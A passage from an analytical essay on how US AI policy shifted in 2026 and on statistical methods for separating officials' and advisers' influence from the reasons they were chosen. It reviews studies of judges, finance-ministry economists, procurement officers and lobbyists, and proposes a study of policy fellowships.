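The force's other members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director and a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members. None of them came from an AI policy think tank. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the force has no statutory authority. The force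 had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, so the deadline is about 1 February 2027.

Trump fired Cairncross, the national cyber director, in November after outages hit airlines, banks and software services, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump names Jay Clayton acting national cyber director*. Clayton, who also led the intelligence agencies and the AI force, filled in until the Senate could confirm Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer.

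### New people, incidents or new capabilities?

Clayton did not cause the change in policy, since he became AI czar four months after Trump signed the June order and five days after the accord. The Hugging Face attack came in July, too late to explain the order, though it probably helped to bring about the accord.

Sacks's departure fits the dates better, because he left shortly before the White House began to consider reviewing models. But Trump, Vance, Bessent and Kratsios had all been in office since early 2025, when the administration took the opposite position. The change in April was a model that could find security flaws in the software that banks and governments depend on. New capabilities therefore explain the June order better than changes in personnel.

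By September 2026 Sacks was backing Amodei's and Altman's warnings, eleven months after he had accused Amodei's company of fear-mongering. He still did not support regulation, and told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down.

The officials' earlier views still shaped what they did. Biden's advisers had made companies report to the government in 2023, when models were far weaker. Trump's advisers waited until a model frightened the banks, then asked companies to cooperate rather than requiring them to. They also gave the work mainly to security agencies and concentrated on cyberattacks.

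If Mowshowitz is right about the lobbying, Sacks helped delay the order by twelve days after he had left his White House job. He might have delayed it much longer if he had still been AI czar.

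## Statistical studies that separate a person's influence from the reasons for choosing them

Any claim about what David Sacks would have done had he still been in the White House in June 2026 is a guess, because there was only one order and one AI czar. Researchers in other fields have had far more cases, such as hundreds of judges hearing similar appeals or thousands of officials making purchases for the government. They look for something that changed who held a post, or what that person believed, for reasons unrelated to the decisions that followed.

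### Judges who took an economics course

From 1976 to 1998 Henry Manne, an early promoter of the economic analysis of law, ran an economics course for American federal judges. Each course lasted at least two weeks and took place at a beachside hotel. The organisers paid all expenses and invited the judges' families, and much of the money came from corporations and pro-business foundations. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. By 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended.

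Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, tested whether the course changed how judges ruled. They compared judges who attended with one another, using the year in which each went. They left out judges who never attended because the two groups already differed, and their rulings were already following different trends.

Economists call this method difference in differences. In an invented example, a judge who takes the course in 1980 votes against regulators in 40% of cases before it and 60% afterwards. Over the same years, a colleague who does not attend until 1985 goes from 45% to 50%. The first judge's rate rose by 20 points and the second's by 5, so the estimated effect of the course is 15 points. The comparison removes the initial gap between the judges and the effect of anything that influenced both equally, such as a new law.

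Two features of the setting make the comparison more credible. First, federal courts assign most cases to judges at random, so a judge back from the course hears much the same mix of cases as colleagues on the same court. A change in the judge's rulings is therefore unlikely to result only from a change in cases. Random assignment doesn't account for why a judge took the course, so Ash and colleagues also rely on the admissions procedure. Manne invited every federal judge and accepted applicants in the order they applied. Until the late 1980s there were more applicants than places, and late applicants had to wait for a later session, so the year a judge attended depended partly on their place in the queue. Older judges tended to attend earlier, but the party of the president who appointed a judge did not predict the year of attendance.

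The table gives the main results for the first few years after the course. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Economics language in appeal-court opinions | 0.36 standard deviations more | 0.10 to 0.61 |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | 16 points more | 3 to 29 |
| Conservative votes in economics cases | 30 points more | 5 to 56 |
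| Conservative votes in other cases | 6 points more | −9 to 20 |
| Prison sentences in criminal trial courts | 6 points more | 1 to 12 |

The language measure starts from eleven terms typical of economic writing about law. Judges seldom use these exact terms, so the researchers used word embeddings, a technique that places words close together if they appear in similar contexts, and scored each opinion by its distance from the economic vocabulary. They also checked whether the judges had merely begun to write like professors, but the opinions did not become more like law-journal articles in general.

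The most serious objection is that judges who were already turning against regulators may have signed up for the course. There is some sign of this, because votes against the agencies had begun to shift in the three years before attendance. Ash and colleagues reply that this earlier shift disappears when they allow each judge a separate trend, and that the other outcomes show no similar shift, but they concede that they cannot rule the objection out. The results for language and for the agencies also hold when each judge's year gets equal weight but not when each case does.

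Some of the wider claims are less certain. Ash and colleagues suggest that the course could account for a tenth of the rise in conservative voting on the appeal courts between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. That calculation uses a long-run effect of 5 points, with a range from −9 to 19. In a 2017 version, they reported that judges picked up economics language from fellow judges who had taken the course, but by 2024 they found little evidence of this.

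Even so, this is better evidence that ideas can change what officials do than anything in the AI cases. The judges were appointed before they attended Manne's course, so nobody chose them for the views they acquired there. The result applies only partly to advisers, because a minister can ignore an adviser, while a federal judge has life tenure and no boss. Supreme Court clerks are a closer parallel. Ash and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Adam Bonica and others, which found that when a justice hired clerks of a different ideology, the justice's votes sometimes shifted. They also cite an experiment in Brazil by Jonas Hjort and others, who told randomly chosen mayors about the results of policy research. The mayors changed their beliefs and their policies, so at least some findings can influence a government without the researchers joining it.

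### Economists in finance ministries

Research on economists in government is closer to the subject of think-tank staff, but governments do not fill those jobs from a queue. Chwieroth (2007), in *Neoliberal economists and capital account liberalization in emerging markets*, asked why so many developing countries removed their controls on money crossing their borders. Extending the theory of epistemic communities, he argues that a coherent team of free-market economists in office mattered, rather than a single minister with that training. To test this, he coded policymakers' professional training and examined whether governments with such teams were more likely to remove the controls.

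Governments don't choose economists at random, which makes the economists' influence hard to isolate. In *The Technical Competence of Economic Policy-Makers in Developed Democracies*, Hallerberg and Wehner (2013) studied how governments choose economic policymakers, using data on about 1,200 of them in EU and OECD democracies since 1973. They treated appointments as a market in which specialists are in limited supply and governments may want them more than generalists with better political skills. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hallerberg and Wehner (2013) reported that a government was 22 per cent more likely to appoint someone with an economics doctorate to head the central bank during a banking crisis. Finance ministers in new democracies also had much more training in economics than those in old ones.

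Crises and new constitutions are also times when governments change economic policy, whoever is in charge. This can badly mislead a study of economists' influence, as an invented example shows. Suppose that economists have no effect and that 50 of 100 governments are in a crisis. Half the governments in a crisis open their capital markets, and a tenth of the others do.

| | Governments with an economist | Of these, opened markets | Governments without one | Of these, opened markets |
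|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a crisis | 30 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Not in a crisis | 10 | 1 | 40 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 16 (40%) | 60 | 14 (23%) |

Within each row, economists make no difference to a government's chance of opening its markets. In the totals, the chance is 40% with economists and 23% without, but only because crises lead governments both to hire economists and to open their markets.

A researcher who knows which governments were in a crisis can compare governments in the same situation, as in the rows. But no data set records whether a president had privately decided to open the markets before looking for a finance minister who would do it. Adding more countries doesn't solve this selection problem, because a study of 1,000 governments would only measure the misleading gap more precisely.

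In *Sustaining open capital accounts*, Leiteritz compares Peru and Colombia. Both had an elite of economists convinced of free-market principles, both faced pressure from the International Monetary Fund, and both opened up in the early 1990s. They then followed different paths, which Leiteritz attributes to different relations between business and the state. Economists may still have helped to start the reforms in both countries, but their presence alone did not determine what happened next.

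### Officials who stay when the president changes

One way to separate people's influence from the reasons they were hired is to follow people who keep their jobs while something else changes. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) matched the personnel records of American federal employees from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to identify the party of almost two million people.

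They first found that presidents select political appointees heavily by party. An appointee was 49 percentage points more likely to be a Democrat under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. The share of Democrats in the career civil service hardly changed, so each new president inherits many officials who probably voted for someone else.

More than 15,000 of those officials were procurement officers, who buy services and building works and monitor the contractors. The researchers examined about 1.08 million contracts and compared each officer's results under a president of their own party with their results under a president of the other party. On average, contracts cost 18.6% more than planned. When the officer and the president shared a party, the overrun was smaller by 1.1% of the contract's initial value, with a 95% range of about 0.3 to 1.9. That is roughly 6% of the average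 overrun, though a 2021 version of the paper put it at 8%. For contracts of at least $25,000, where an officer's effort probably matters more, the reduction was 1.8% of the initial value.

Spenkuch and colleagues tested whether managers give easier contracts to officers of the president's party. They predicted each contract's overrun from features known in advance, such as size, length and industry, and found that these officers did not get contracts with lower predicted overruns, or fewer contracts. The effect was about the same size when Obama replaced Bush as when Trump replaced Obama, so it does not seem to depend on one party or one president. Surveys of federal staff suggest that the cause is morale, since employees reported working harder and identifying more with their agency's mission when their own party held the White House.

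A procurement officer doesn't make policy, so this doesn't measure the kind of influence that matters for advisers. But it does complicate the usual contrast between influence and selection. If people who agree with the boss do the job better, an official benefits from hiring for shared views, and the person hired can affect how well a policy works without changing its direction.

The same method would be hard to use on AI advisers. It requires people who stay while presidents change, and most senior AI advisers were political appointees who left with their president. The researchers at the British AI Security Institute come closest, since they stayed through a change of government, but only a few of them hold top positions.

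### Lobbyists who lose their senator

Turnover in Congress can also show what a personal connection is worth. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2010), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, studied people who had worked for a member of Congress and then joined a lobbying firm. These lobbyists earn more than others, but they may just be more able or know more about how Congress works. When a senator leaves office, a lobbyist who once worked for them keeps that ability and knowledge and loses only the connection to someone in power.

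The data cover 1998 to 2008 in six-month periods. When a lobbyist's former employer left Congress, the researchers compared that lobbyist's revenue with the revenue of other former aides from the same party and chamber whose employers had stayed. After a senator left, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24% on average, or about $182,000 a year for the typical former aide. The drop came within one six-month period and lasted, and it was concentrated among lobbyists whose politician had sat on a powerful committee, such as Finance or Appropriations in the Senate. Losing a House member had a smaller effect, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

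Only 88 lobbyists in the sample lost a senator, so the estimate has a narrower base than the size of the lobbying industry suggests. Revenue here means the full value of every contract a lobbyist worked on, so the $182,000 is not a loss of pay. If four people share a $40,000 contract, each gets credit for $40,000.

Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that the drop in revenue was out of line with earlier trends, which counts against one alternative explanation. If weak lobbyists came from the offices of weak senators and both were in decline before the election, revenue should already have been falling. Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) quotes an early abstract in which they reported the same sharp drop in a small group of unexpected exits.

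The study shows that clients pay for access, but it doesn't show that the access changed any law, and clients may overestimate what a lobbyist can do for them. The lobbyists also left government to sell their contacts, whereas think tank analysts move into government. But the design suggests a useful test for a think tank. If its influence depends on a former colleague in office, its proposals should do worse soon after that person leaves, even if it keeps publishing the same advice.

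### Influence that a count of appointments misses

All these studies compare people who had something, such as training, a shared party or a connection, with people who lacked it at the time, so they cannot detect an influence that reaches everyone at once.

Berman, whose history of program budgeting makes a similar point, has worked with another sociologist, Daniel Hirschman, on how economics affects policy when no economist is involved. In a 2015 summary on Oxford University Press's blog, they described two routes. One is through tools such as cost-benefit analysis. Once the law requires it for each new regulation, the costs become much more visible, and effects that nobody can quantify may drop out of the debate. The other is through a style of reasoning that people carry into jobs whose titles have nothing to do with economics.

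If everyone ends up reasoning like an economist, a comparison between trained and untrained people will show no effect, even though the influence is at its greatest. The study of judges may be an example. In the first years after the course, the judges who had attended used clearly more economics language than their colleagues. Over the long run the difference was 0.03 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. The judges may have forgotten what they learned, or their colleagues may have caught up, since those colleagues took the same course later and law schools were teaching more economics every year.

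AI policy already has at least one tool of this kind. Counting the operations used to train a model lets lawyers turn a vague worry about powerful AI into a written threshold. California's legislators used a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2025 without needing anyone from RAND or the Biden White House on their staff. Counting think-tank alumni in Sacramento, or studying who left and when, would miss the spread of this tool.

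### Tracing copied text

Tracing words instead of people can catch some of this. In a text-reuse study, a program cuts each think-tank paper and government document into short overlapping runs of words, perhaps six or eight long, and looks for runs that appear in both. It has to discard stock phrases that thousands of unrelated documents share, such as the name of a law or "not later than 180 days after". A person can then read and date the unusual passages that remain.

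Even a long match doesn't show who copied whom, as with the figure of 10^26 in Alstott's testimony and Biden's executive order. The method also misses reworded ideas, and rewording is a routine part of government lawyers' work. Measures of meaning, like the one Ash and colleagues used on judges, catch more paraphrases but also more coincidences. When staff draft with AI models, two of them can also get similar sentences from the same model without having read the same paper.

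Text reuse is therefore most useful as one measurement inside a comparison of people.

### A study that AI policy could support

Junior posts suit statistical study because there are enough of them. At most a few dozen people have held senior AI jobs in the White House and the safety institutes, too few for any statistical method to show much. Fellowships place specialists in congressional offices and agencies every year for fixed terms, and congressional offices regularly publish bills, amendments, letters and questions at hearings.

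The study would need three sets of documents from before each placement:

- a statement of what the fellow wants the government to do
- the fellow's earlier papers and those of any think tank the fellow worked for
- everything the host office published on AI in the previous two years

Many fellows are technologists who have never written about policy, so a study would need to collect their proposals directly. Horizon could ask each applicant for ten specific proposals and seal the lists until the study ended.

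Researchers would then remove every proposal that the host office had already supported or that was common in the field. For two years after the placement, readers who did not know where each fellow had gone would check the office's published texts for the remaining proposals.

The best way to measure the effect of having a fellow is to compare offices that got one with offices that asked for one and didn't get one, or got one only a year or two later. Both groups would have wanted a fellow at about the same time, just as the judges waiting for a place on Manne's course wanted the same thing as those already attending. Readers would check both groups' texts against the same lists.

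To separate the individual's influence from the network's, the readers could also score each host office against the lists of proposals from fellows who went elsewhere. If an office moved towards its own fellow's proposals more than towards the others', that particular person probably mattered. If it moved towards all of them equally, and offices without a fellow did not, any fellow from the programme might have had the same effect.

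How many offices this needs depends on how large the effect is. Suppose that 10% of offices without a fellow would take up at least one of the listed proposals anyway, and that 25% of offices with one do. The usual formula for the number of offices in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm, is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

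With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.25, this gives 7.84 × 0.2775 / 0.0225 ≈ 97.

| Take-up without a fellow | Take-up with a fellow | Offices needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 196 |
| 10% | 25% | 97 |
| 10% | 40% | 29 |

The 15 congressional placements that the Washington Examiner counted for Horizon are too few even for the bottom row. Adding TechCongress's 15 from 2026 would make the sample large enough for that row. A study that enrolled 30 host offices a year would need more than three years, and an equal number of comparison offices, to detect the 15-point effect. It would take longer if the same offices hosted more than one fellow, since a second fellow in one senator's office is not an independent case.

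A larger sample would not solve the problem of hiring, because an office that takes a fellow may be about to start work on AI anyway, just as some judges may already have been turning against regulators when they signed up for the course. Checking what the office published beforehand would reveal some of this, but not a plan the senator had never shared. A lottery would work better. When two offices want the same fellow and the fellow would accept either, Horizon could choose between them at random and offer the other office a different candidate. That would show whether a particular fellow's ideas appeared in whichever office the fellow joined. To measure the effect of having any fellow at all, a programme with more willing hosts than fellows could draw lots to decide which offices had to wait a year. Either lottery would be easy to run, although hosts and fellows might resent it, and the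 results would apply only to offices that wanted a fellow.

Secrecy limits what the study can detect, and a lottery can't fix that. A fellow's biggest success may be persuading a senator to drop a bad clause, which leaves no public record. Agencies publish much less of their drafting than Congress does, and the White House publishes even less. Agencies could help by storing dated drafts with a record of who proposed each change, and releasing them after a few years. Until they do, finding no effect in published texts might mean that the fellows changed nothing, or that they had their influence before anything was published.
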